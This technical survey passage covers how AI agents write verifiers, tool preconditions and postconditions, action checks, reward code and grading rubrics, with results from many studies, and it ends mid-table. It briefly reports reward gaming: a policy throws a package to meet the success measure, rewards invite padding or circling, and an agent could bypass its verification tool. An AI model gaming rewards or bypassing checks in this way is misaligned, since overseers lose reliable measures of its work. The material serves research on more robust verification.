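For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier for a repair task in Django, a Python framework for websites. To stop candidate patches from tampering with the tests, the verifier rejected any patch that changed a file with one of three names. One was `__init__.py`, a name that Python projects also use for ordinary source files. The agent then tested the verifier on its own correct patch, which edited `query.py`, and fixed several problems until the correct patch passed and the wrong patches failed.

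The verifier rejected all four valid patches in the hidden set because each edited an ordinary `__init__.py` file, and the verifier banned that filename. The four patches were versions of a single repair, so their rejections reflect one mistake. Another verifier, which the same model wrote in Claude Code, protected the test files without banning the name. It accepted all four valid patches and, like the faulty verifier, rejected all ten invalid ones, so the ban added no protection against the tested errors.

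The untested assumption can be about format. In a DNA-analysis task, according to the tool's documentation, the mutation type defaults to "insertion" if the caller leaves it out. A verifier by Qwen3.7 Plus treated a missing value as an empty string and so rejected valid calls. The model's own tests didn't catch this because every correct solution in them spelled the value out. In the restaurant task, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifier received each set of calls as both structured data and raw text. It required the raw text to be in JSON format, which the task did not, and so rejected all seven valid solutions. The agent's tests supplied only the structured data, so they never ran the faulty check.

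More tests of the same kind would not have helped, nor would more tests on wrong solutions. If a wrong patch also edits a file that the verifier bans without justification, the verifier may reject it for that reason alone, and the rejection still looks correct. To expose an unjustified condition, the agent has to vary something the task permits, for example by repairing the bug in another file or omitting an optional value. Yin and colleagues recommend this but did not test whether it improves verifiers.

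Yin and colleagues traced 119 false rejections to unjustified conditions in 16 of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers. Eight of these had passed tests that shared their assumptions. The other eight, including the one for the credit card, had never accepted a correct solution. The 16 were picked to explain known failures, so the even split does not show how common either problem is.

Models also add requirements when they judge code directly. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) classifies the reasons models give for rejecting correct programs. These reasons include unstated constraints, needless concerns about rounding, and nonexistent boundary errors.

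### Conditions before and after each step

A verifier for finished work reports a problem only after the agent has acted. For a single step, the agent can instead check a precondition, which must hold before the step runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. This pairing comes from Hoare logic, a 1969 method for proving programs correct.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attaches a precondition and a postcondition to every tool. The software around the model keeps a record of verified facts, and the model can call a tool only if the record satisfies the tool's precondition. If the result fails the postcondition, the software discards it and leaves the record unchanged. For example, a tool that cancels a booking might require a verified booking number before the call and a confirmation for that booking in the result.

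With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed an average of 57.0% of the tasks in three areas of a benchmark of real-world tools. The average fell to 52.5% without preconditions, 46.2% without postconditions and 37.6% without either. A plain agent completed 36.0%. Postconditions probably matter more because a bad result that enters the record can cause errors in every later step, whereas many impossible calls would fail anyway.

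The conditions rejected 29.4% of all tool calls. They blocked 17.6% before they ran, most often because the model had made up a value such as an ID, and rejected 11.8% afterwards, most often because the result was empty. These figures include any mistaken rejections. An empty result can be correct, for instance when a customer has no past disputes.

Tool conditions can draw on the tool's documentation, but conditions for a subgoal that the agent sets itself have to be written during planning. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriMAP, a system in which GPT-4.1 divides a task into subtasks and writes Python checks or natural-language criteria for each. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, does the subtasks without seeing the overall task. If any check fails, GPT-4o-mini tries again, and after three failed attempts GPT-4.1 writes a new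 plan.

One competition problem asks whether some *x* never solves the following equation, whatever the value of *a*:

(1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0.

The small model solved for *a*, found that the denominator is zero at *x* = 2 and *x* = −2, and gave both as answers. But at −2 the left side of the equation is zero for every *a*, so −2 always solves it. At 2 the left side is always 16, so 2 never solves the equation and is the only right answer. An ordinary model verifier that was given only the latest step accepted both answers. VeriMAP's plan had passed the earlier work to this step and attached a Python check, which caught the mistake.

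On BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, VeriMAP solved 40.5% of the tasks, compared with 28.4% for a similar system with a general model verifier and 36.5% for GPT-4.1 working alone. The general verifier accepted every wrong program. VeriMAP's checks averaged 14 Python runs per task. They accepted wrong work on 23.0% of the tasks and rejected correct work on 21.6%.

VeriMAP's checks helped less with mathematics. On competition problems, it scored 41.2%, compared with 40.8% for GPT-4.1 alone. It accepted wrong answers on 55.4% of the problems, so nearly all of its wrong answers had passed its checks. This is partly expected, because the system stops revising as soon as the checks pass.

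An agent can also compare a prediction with what happens. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), the agent plays puzzle games with unknown rules and writes a program that predicts the next screen. A separate tool carries out the planned moves in the game and stops at the first screen that differs from the prediction. Because the tool checks against the game itself, it catches a wrong prediction even if the agent has misunderstood the rules. However, the agent can bypass the tool by making moves directly, and only its prompt discourages this.

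Code cannot check every such condition. For agents that use websites, *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) has a model judge whether the page satisfies the subgoal, and the agent then continues, tries again or changes its plan. *Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026) puts a similar judgement before the action. If the current goal is not yet feasible, the agent works on the missing prerequisite first.

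### Looking for evidence against an action

Before taking an action that is hard to undo, such as sending money or deleting a file, an agent can check every condition it has thought of and still be wrong about something else. Suppose a user asks it to split last night's dinner bill among the people who came. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list, then sends the payment requests. One guest had cancelled by message, but the agent had no reason to check the messages, so it asks someone who wasn't there to pay.

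Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, have the agent look for evidence that an action is wrong. Their method, BlackSwan, holds back any action that would change data, which they call a write. The agent then goes through three stages:

1. It states what this action should achieve, leaving aside the rest of the task.
2. It lists up to five specific ways in which the action could be wrong. Each doubt has to concern a particular part of the code and be something that an observation could settle.
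3. It tries to settle every doubt by looking at earlier results or reading more data, without changing anything. It marks each one as confirmed, dismissed or deferred.

If even one doubt is confirmed, the agent does not take the action and uses the evidence to draft another. In the dinner example, the agent might doubt that everyone on the guest list came, then read the messages and find the cancellation.

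The prompt suggests five kinds of doubt about an action. The action may affect the wrong object, cover only some of the objects, use a wrong value, or run into something already present, such as an item left in a shopping cart. It may also fail to do what the user asked for. Before taking the action that ends the task, the agent instead looks for parts it has not done.

Oh and colleagues tested BlackSwan on AppWorld, in which an agent handles a fictional user's requests across nine simulated apps. On the 417 harder tasks, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters completed 58.4% as a plain agent and 84.7% with BlackSwan. The best competing method, *ACCORD* (2026), completed 69.8%. It intercepts each write and gathers the evidence needed to support it. BlackSwan also improved the results of three other models on AppWorld. In a simulated online shop, it raised the Qwen model's success rate from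 38.1% to 50.8%.

To find out why it worked, they varied two features separately on the harder AppWorld tasks, with the model's extended reasoning turned off:

| | Doubts fixed before testing | Doubts formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| Look for how the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Look for what the action needs to be right | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for errors helped only when the agent had to write down its doubts first. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model otherwise tends to raise only doubts it expects to resolve easily. Once the list is fixed, the model has to give a verdict on every doubt. In confirmatory self-testing, by contrast, the agent never tries the case that could prove it wrong.

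These two features appear to explain only part of the overall gain. In the table, the version with neither still completed 72.6% of the tasks, compared with 48.0% for the plain agent without extended reasoning in the main experiment. Some of the improvement probably comes from other aids in BlackSwan's software, such as a rule that the agent must read a function's documentation before calling it.

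Every agent's most common error was omitting a required change. A check on proposed writes cannot catch this error because the agent never proposes the missing change. BlackSwan still reduced omissions to 16.1 per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD, perhaps partly because it searches for unfinished work at the end. BlackSwan rejected the closing action in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones. ACCORD did so in 1.8% and 4.1%, so its rejections of the closing action did not indicate failure.

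On the three models that gained most, BlackSwan cost between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much as the plain agent, and it rejected 54.4% of the actions it examined. A mistaken rejection does little damage, since the action has not run and the agent can propose it again. But after three new drafts, the agent runs the last one even if a doubt about it remains.

Deferred doubts do not block an action either. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot resolve instructions with several plausible readings, and they suggest passing a doubt to the user if it recurs. In the payments example, the agent might well suspect that the day comes before the month and search the company's records for a date like 17/04/2026. If it found none, it would mark the doubt as deferred and deliver the table.

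## Writing reward code

Tests and verifiers usually return a result only for finished work, which is often too little information for training. A robot that fails to open a door a thousand times gets the same result each time, with no indication of which attempt came closest. A reward function can also give credit for partial progress, such as getting a hand onto the handle. Engineers have mostly written these functions by trial and error, and since 2023 language models have been writing them too.

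### Why partial progress has to count

In reinforcement learning, a policy (the program that picks a robot's or game character's actions) tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each step and changes to collect more reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on small grid puzzles. In one puzzle, DoorKey, a character has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. When only reaching the goal earned a reward, policies on an 8-by-8 grid succeeded 2.3% of the time after about 3,000 attempts. With a hand-written reward function that also rewarded progress, they succeeded every time.

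Extra rewards can also teach a policy the wrong behavior. A model wrote one reward function for DoorKey that gave 0.02 for every step forward. Reaching the goal gives at most 1, so 50 steps forward earned at least as much. The policy learned to walk in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time.

Potential-based shaping, a method from 1999, prevents a character from collecting reward by walking in circles. It gives each state *s* a score Φ(*s*) for how promising it is, and adds a reward of γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) for moving from *s* to *s*′, where γ is a number just below 1. A character that walks in a circle ends where it began, so its gains and losses roughly cancel. Adding rewards of this form doesn't change which policy is best. However, language models don't have to write rewards in this form, and the rewards in this study aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

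### The reward design problem

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, state the task formally, adapting a definition from 2010. Let *M* be the environment, *R* the code of a reward function, and *A*ₘ(*R*) the policy that a training algorithm produces in *M* when it trains on *R*. The fitness function *F* measures how well a trained policy does the task. The problem is to find the *R* that maximises

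*F*(*A*ₘ(*R*)).

The reward *R* scores each moment of training, and the fitness function *F* scores the resulting policy. For opening a cabinet, *F* might be 1 if the door ends up open and 0 otherwise, while *R* might give points for moving the hand to the handle, gripping it and pulling. Comparing two reward functions requires training a policy on each and scoring both policies with *F*. The points collected during training don't show which reward function is better, because one can give more points than the other without producing a better policy.

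### Eureka

Eureka, the system that Ma and colleagues built, searches for *R* as follows:

1. The software gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines variables such as positions and speeds. It leaves out any existing reward code.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently. Each returns a total and the value of every component. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
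3. The software trains a policy on each working function and scores the policies with *F*.
4. It takes the best function of the round and lists how *F* and each component changed during training. Ma and colleagues call this summary reward reflection.
5. GPT-4 gets the function and the summary, and writes 16 revised versions.

Eureka makes five runs per task, each starting fresh and lasting five rounds, and can try up to 400 reward functions in total.

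The prompt includes instructions for reading the summary. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a component hardly changes, training can't improve it as written, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should scale it down. When Ma and colleagues removed the component values and showed GPT-4 only *F*, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%. Writing 32 functions at once also gave worse results than writing two rounds of 16.

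In one example, a robotic hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4's first version of the reward included the term exp(−20*d*), where *d* is the orientation error. This term is 1 when the orientation is perfect and falls towards 0 as the error grows. A later version raised 20 to 30, which lowered the term from 0.135 to 0.050 at *d* = 0.1, but only from 0.82 to 0.74 at *d* = 0.01. The new version therefore rewards the last bit of precision relatively more, but gives less guidance while the object is still far from its target.

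The other parts of the example contain mistakes. The first version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, which rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away. A revision replaced this with exp(−10 × distance), which is highest at contact. Another revision subtracted a penalty when the object turned faster than 0.5, but the penalty as printed, exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), shrinks as the speed rises, from 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 to 0.007 at 1.5. Eureka keeps a function if the policy trained on it scores well on *F*, without checking whether each term does what its name suggests.

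Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. It matched or beat the benchmark's expert-written rewards on 24 of them (83%), with an average normalised improvement of 52%. On nine of the tasks they used the human-normalised score,

(Eureka's result − result of training on *F* alone) / |experts' result − result of training on *F* alone|,

so 0 means no better than training on *F* directly, and 1 means as good as the experts' reward. The comparison gave Eureka an advantage, since it could choose among hundreds of functions by their *F* scores and the experts' reward was a single fixed function. On the other hand, the training settings had been tuned to suit the experts' rewards.

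Most of Eureka's reward functions correlated only weakly with the experts' functions, even when they led to better policies. A few correlated negatively and still performed much better than the experts' functions. The correlation was lower on harder tasks. Similarity to an expert's reward function is therefore a poor test of generated reward code.

### People wrote the fitness functions

GPT-4 wrote *R*, but the benchmarks' developers had written *F* for every task. Some examples:

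| Task | Fitness function |
|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | How long the pole stays up |
| Make a humanoid run | Distance gained at each step |
| Open a cabinet | 1 if the door is open by more than 0.39, otherwise 0 |
| Turn an object in the hand | Number of successes in a row, with an orientation error below 0.1 counting as a success |

These functions are short, but the search depends on them. *F* is an outside oracle, which the agent in the payments example did not have. If GPT-4 gets the sign of a distance wrong in *R*, the policy trained on *R* will probably score badly on *F*, and another reward function will replace it.

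*F* can even correct a bad task description. One of the 29 tasks is named DoorCloseInward, but its official description describes a closed door that has to be opened. Its *F* counts a success when a handle distance is below 0.5, presumably when the door is shut. A model that followed the description would write a reward for opening the door, and the resulting policy would fail on *F*.

However, selection removes only the mistakes that lower *F*. For the running humanoid, *F* measures forward progress and ignores how the robot moves. Ma and colleagues therefore ran a version in which a person watched the robot and described what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. When 20 people were shown pairs of videos, a large majority preferred the robot trained this way, although it ran a little slower than the one selected by *F*.

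### Newer searches, same measure

Several later systems keep Eureka's loop but change how the model proposes reward functions. *RF-Agent* (2026) uses a tree search in which the model branches off from earlier functions. *MLREF* (2026) evolves reusable pieces of reward functions instead of whole functions, and reports gains of 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation over earlier methods.

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model three roles. The Explorer proposes unfamiliar kinds of reward, the Guardian makes small changes to the best function so far, and the Evolver combines two good ones. The software keeps the five best functions found so far, whereas Eureka starts each round from the best function of the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. R2E gives most of its 16 attempts per round to the Explorer at first, then gradually shifts more of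 them to the other two roles.

Chang and colleagues ran R2E and its competitors with the same model, Qwen3-Max. R2E had the highest average result on all 14 tasks. On the six tasks with human-normalised scores, much of its lead comes from one task, opening a cabinet. Policies trained with the experts' reward opened it only 12.3% of the time, while those trained with R2E's reward opened it every time, which gives R2E a score of 8.1 on that task. The last column below excludes this task.

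| System | Average score, six tasks | Average score without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

R2E still ranks first, but its advantage over the experts' rewards falls from 149% to 36%. Like Eureka, it selects reward functions using the benchmark's own measure of success.

Training a policy on every candidate takes most of the time in these methods, so some systems try to avoid it. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, guides the model with correlation scores at first and uses training results only in later stages. According to a survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a system named CARD revises reward code using records of the policy's behaviour, without training a new policy in every round. Using a faster substitute for *F* can lead a system to discard a reward function that would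 have trained a good policy.

### How generated rewards fail

Wang, Tang and colleagues studied why reward functions fail on tasks where success is rare. They found two common problems. One is reward flooding, in which small repeated rewards outweigh the reward for finishing, as with the circling DoorKey policy. The other is a misread interface, where the code might use the wrong number for an action or try to read information that the environment doesn't provide. More rarely, the rewards are too small to guide the policy.

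The system starts with a short trial of 500 attempts. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the policy succeeds less than 20% of the time, the system warns the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, about possible flooding. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, it warns that the rewards may be too weak. The model can revise its reward function up to three times before full training. The table shows success rates on four of the puzzles.

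| Puzzle | Reward only for success | Model's first function | After revision | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On LavaGap and FourRooms, policies did best without the extra rewards. The character can already reach the goal fairly often there, so extra rewards are more likely to steer the policy away from the goal than to help it.

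On DoorKey, success depended mostly on which reward function the model wrote. The standard deviation of the success rate was 0.3 percentage points across random seeds for the same function, but 47.5 points across functions. With most functions, the agent either learned the task or failed almost completely. Writing three functions and picking the best after a short trial led to 92.3% success, close to the 97.6% from diagnosis and revision.

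Much of the benefit of revision came from telling the model about common mistakes. On KeyCorridor, policies succeeded 11.5% of the time when the model saw only the trial's results and 70.7% when it also had a general list of failures to avoid. When it got the specific warnings as well, they succeeded 86.7% of the time, though this last difference could be due to chance.

In a stricter comparison, Wang, Tang and colleagues gave Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro this list and a full description of the interface before their first attempts. None of the resulting functions misread the interface. Revision changed success rates on DoorKey and KeyCorridor by amounts ranging from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 15.7, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Diagnosis has less to fix when the prompt is complete and the model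 is strong. Opus 5's first functions already gave 91.1% success on DoorKey and 84.2% on KeyCorridor, and its revised functions gave 99.9% on both.

### When success is only part of the task

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a humanoid robot has to walk up to a package, stand behind it, and push it to a target while keeping contact. The benchmark counts a success when the package reaches the target. Eureka found a reward that taught the robot to throw the package to the target, which counted as a success by the measure Eureka was using.

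In the Reward Design Agent (RDA), GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward component for each. After training, it watches videos of each policy, scores how well the robot did every subtask, and explains the score. The software picks the reward function with the highest average score, and GPT-5 revises both the subtasks and the code. RDA never uses the benchmark's measure of success to choose a function.

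In one round, the robot leaned its torso against the box and pushed it forward. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the box at 0.5 and noted that the contact was weak. It then multiplied the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact values, so the robot gets no reward for moving the box if either hand has no contact (0). The average would still be 0.5 if the other hand had full contact (1). Over five rounds, the robot's alignment with the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. RDA's policy had been getting the box to the target every time since early in the search, so the success rate could not have guided this improvement.

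Across four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for alignment and Eureka scored 0.47, but Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the two systems had similar scores on both measures. In a test on one humanoid task and one tabletop task, adding video analysis to Eureka's loop raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Splitting the task into subtasks improved alignment only a little but raised the success rate from 0.83 to 1.0.

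Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, assigned the alignment scores, also from videos. This favours RDA, which selects its functions by a similar judgement, while Eureka doesn't use video. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 miss the same faults, the scores won't reflect them. However, a robot throwing a package instead of pushing it is easy to spot.

*Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025) also uses a model that can interpret images, instead of human feedback, to judge policies. Its policies succeeded 93.73% of the time on average across four manipulation tasks, more often than policies trained on expert-designed rewards.

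### When the fitness function is missing or model-written

Software may treat a missing measure of success as failure. Wang, Tang and colleagues ran their diagnosis on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, that have to move forward. These tasks have no defined point of success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero alongside rewards of around 2,000. This looked like extreme flooding, so the software warned the model after every trial, and the model kept removing useful parts of its reward. Replacing the warning rule with one that checked for falling or flat rewards ended the false warnings but didn't produce clearly better policies.

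Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, had the model write *F* as well. Their system, LEARN-Opt, gets only a description of the robot and the goal. After the first policies have run, the model proposes a measure of performance, then writes code to calculate it and a rule for ranking the policies. It does this three times, and the three rankers vote on the best reward function in each round.

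Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt, Eureka and a version of LEARN-Opt with human-written measures 10 times each on five tasks. All three used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. The table shows the result of the average run, scored by the human-written measures on training seeds that the search had not used.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt, own measures | LEARN-Opt, human measures |
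|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole: angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 6.88 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Four-legged robot: speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid: speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet: share of time open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

In the average run, none of the systems beat the simulator's original reward on any task. This includes Eureka, which had human-written measures, so a good *F* isn't enough if the model rarely writes a good *R*. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute the cabinet result to a gap between the goal and the simulator code that Eureka showed the model. Giving LEARN-Opt human measures helped a great deal with the quadcopter and the four-legged robot, but hardly at all with the humanoid and the cabinet.

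The best of LEARN-Opt's 10 runs, chosen using human measures, did better than the original reward on four of the five tasks. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that the system can work without human measures if it is run several times, but someone without such a measure would have 10 reward functions and no reliable way to choose among them. Asking the model for more measures did not solve this. In a separate test, the rankers agreed less often with the human measures as the number of generated measures increased.

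### Rewards for training language models

Most work on generated reward code concerns robots. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) applied the same loop to a language model. Kimi K2 wrote 50 reward functions over five rounds to train a small Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Every training run also used three human-written rewards, two for the answer's format and one for its correctness. The correctness reward was 3 points for an exactly right answer and −1.5 for a wrong one.

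The best single function gave 3 points for reasoning of three lines or more, whether or not the answer was correct. A right answer earned the same number of points. Adding this function raised accuracy from 43.8% to 64.9%, and the best combination of five generated functions reached 66.0%. Five functions picked at random lowered accuracy to 2.4%, even with the human-written rewards still in place. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute the gain to the ranked results given to Kimi K2 between rounds. But the random five included a function that had ruined training when used alone, which is enough to explain the collapse.

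The typical generated function added almost nothing. The average F1 score, which tracks accuracy in this study, rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the fifth, compared with 0.609 for the human-written rewards alone. Most of the gain therefore came from selecting the best functions, which relied on correct answers that people had supplied. Ahmadi and colleagues selected the functions using the same test questions they used to report results. With 1,319 questions, this could inflate the accuracy by a few percentage points, but not by 22.

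A reward for writing more lines gives a model a reason to pad its answers. Ahmadi and colleagues found little sign of padding, since correct answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5) and a higher density of arithmetic. The training method could also explain this. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The trained model wrote about six lines on average, so most of its answers would have received the full 3 points for length. A bonus that every answer receives doesn't affect which answers are above average. This reward probably taught the model to write out its reasoning and then had little further effect. The DoorKey reward for walking had no maximum, so more walking always increased it.

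For agents that use tools, models also write the environments. Wang, Xu and colleagues (*Agent World Model*, 2026) generated 1,000 simulated services, such as shops and travel sites, and 10,000 tasks. For each task, a model wrote code that compares the service's database before and after the agent's work. A judging model then makes the final decision from this comparison and a record of the agent's actions. The researchers did not rely on code alone because a timeout or a fault in the generated service could make good work look like a failure.

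Such faults can be common. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks in unverified, model-written web environments. Rewards for partial progress helped only a little, because the conditions that detected progress were unreliable when the environment was inconsistent. These rewards helped most after the environments were verified and repaired.

No human-written *F* selects the verification code for these 10,000 tasks. Agents trained in the generated services improved on three outside benchmarks, so the rewards were useful overall, but this result doesn't identify which rewards were wrong. According to *VerifierBench*, a faulty verifier used in training can repeatedly reward the same violation, or discard valid solutions. With a method like GRPO, a verifier that rejects everything mainly wastes computing time, because every attempt gets the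 same reward and the model learns nothing. A verifier that accepts one valid method and rejects another does more harm, because it trains the model to avoid a method that works.

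## Writing rubrics for steps that code cannot judge

Code can check that a literature summary fits on one page and that every link in it works, but not whether it gives a fair account of the studies. Code also can't judge whether a plan or a design is good, because two good ones may have almost nothing in common. For these steps, an agent can write a rubric for a judging model to apply.

A rubric can replace a test suite in the agent's loop, as in Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, where a grader reports which criteria the work passed or failed. Rubrics can also apply to single actions. In *TRCA* (2026), a model writes the rubric items before training starts. The items credit the agent for finding relevant evidence or completing part of the task, and flag invalid actions.

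### From verdicts to a score

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual score as a weighted sum. Let *v* be 1 if the work meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and let *w* be the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1:

score = (*w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ).

A criterion can also describe a fault. In the formula used in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), an answer earns that criterion's weight if it avoids the fault.

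Suppose an agent has to summarise the research on whether a four-day week raises productivity. Most studies reported gains, but they followed companies that volunteered for the change. One study compared such companies with similar ones that kept a five-day week, and found no difference in productivity. Summary A is a page long, covers six studies of volunteers, and concludes that the four-day week raises productivity. Summary B is half a page long, covers four studies including the comparison, and explains why the others could mislead.

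| Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits on one page | 1 | Met | Met |
| Gives the size of each effect | 1 | Met | Met |
| Covers at least five studies | 1 | Met | Not met |
| Evaluates the evidence thoroughly | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Score | | 6/6 = 1.00 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

The last criterion doesn't specify what a thorough evaluation contains, so a judge can easily pass A for its length and fail B for its brevity. If it is replaced with "says which studies had a comparison group and what they found", A fails it and drops to 3/6, or 0.50, while B passes and rises to 5/6, or 0.83.

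In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction. A judge can apply "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" just by reading the answer, but must already know the explanation to apply "gives a scientifically accurate explanation". They measured how well four judges agreed with a fifth using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.72 for criteria that contained the needed content and 0.61 for those that left it to the judge, although only 59 of the 5,386 criteria were of the second kind.

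An agent can't write the better criterion if it doesn't know that comparison groups matter, so the quality of a rubric depends on what its author knows.

### Where the criteria come from

The method that takes the least work is to have the model write the rubric from the prompt alone. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses a version of this as a baseline. The model identifies the task and its stated constraints, sketches what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail, and then writes four to seven yes-or-no questions. Such a rubric reflects the user's goal only as far as the model infers it from the prompt.

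A rubric can make a judge less accurate. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o pick the better of two answers to difficult questions. It was right 55.6% of the time with no rubric and 42.9% of the time, worse than guessing, with a rubric written from the prompt.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared models' rubrics with human ones on 1,147 pairs of answers. They picked difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Seven judging models improved, some slightly and some a lot, when they used their own rubrics instead of none, but they were still right only 47% to 60% of the time. With human rubrics, the same models were right 73% to 85% of the time. The people wrote their rubrics from the instructions without seeing the answers,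 so they had no more information than the models did.

Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two human criteria per task.

Some of the models' rubrics led the judge to reverse the right verdict. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, but the model's rubric required a correct calculation, so the judge rejected an answer that asked and accepted one that assumed 3%. A rubric for the payments table could fail in the same way if it required correct monthly totals but not a question about the date format.

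A second method uses sample answers to write the rubric. In QUBRIC, a model compares a strong model's answer with one from the model being trained. It turns the task's explicit constraints into criteria, adds criteria for content that only the strong model's answer has, notes what both answers share, and splits broad criteria into single points. To connect the rubric to the goal, the method assumes that the strong model's answer is better. If both answers ignore the study with a comparison group, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

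Shen and colleagues gave the rubric writer eight sample answers, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 42.9% to 66.8%. They then improved the rubric in several ways:

- If more than two of the eight answers met a criterion, the model split it into narrower ones.
- The software dropped criteria that favoured a weak model's answers over a strong model's.
- It also dropped near-duplicates and reduced the weight of overlapping criteria, so that one quality wouldn't count several times.

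Accuracy rose to 73.3%. On a second benchmark, which consists of human preferences, sample answers alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 67.1% with no rubric to 64.7%. The refined rubrics raised it to 71.2% with equal weights and 73.7% with weights adjusted for overlap.

The model can also research the task before writing the rubric. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) have an agent search in several rounds for relevant facts, constraints and common mistakes, then turn what it found into separate criteria. These outside sources tie the rubric to the goal. The agent could learn from a search that volunteer studies are unreliable, but not what a particular user wants from the summary.

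Rubrics can also draw on evidence from past attempts. *SkillCoach* (2026) uses such evidence to revise its rubrics for how an agent works. The revised rubrics covered 83.7% of the key points in human references, up from 71.6% before revision.

### Writing the rubric before the answer

A model can also write a rubric during its reasoning and then follow it. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to do this on prompts with several instructions. When prompted for essay-writing advice in capital letters and no more than 30 words, a model using ordinary reasoning listed the constraints, broke at least one, and concluded that it had met them all. The model that first wrote a rubric gave 16 words of advice in capitals.

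The model learned the format from 5,000 examples by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reinforcement learning then combined three rewards, with a separate trained verifier deciding whether the answer met each criterion:

| Reward | Weight | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference rubric | 0.3 | Meeting the criteria supplied with the training data |
| Own rubric | 0.5 | Meeting the criteria the model has just written |
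| Format | 0.2 | Writing a readable rubric of about 10 criteria |

Without the format reward, the model could write a couple of trivial criteria and meet them both. For a readable rubric with *n* criteria, the format reward is

max(0, 1 − |*n* − 10| / 5),

so it is 1 for 10 criteria, 0.4 for seven, and 0 for five or fewer. However, the formula only counts criteria. Ten trivial ones would earn the full reward.

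Yu and colleagues tested the trained models on three instruction-following benchmarks. They also gave each model's rubrics to another Qwen model as a guide for judging other answers.

| Training | Average on three benchmarks | Judging accuracy with the model's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.2 | 71.7% |
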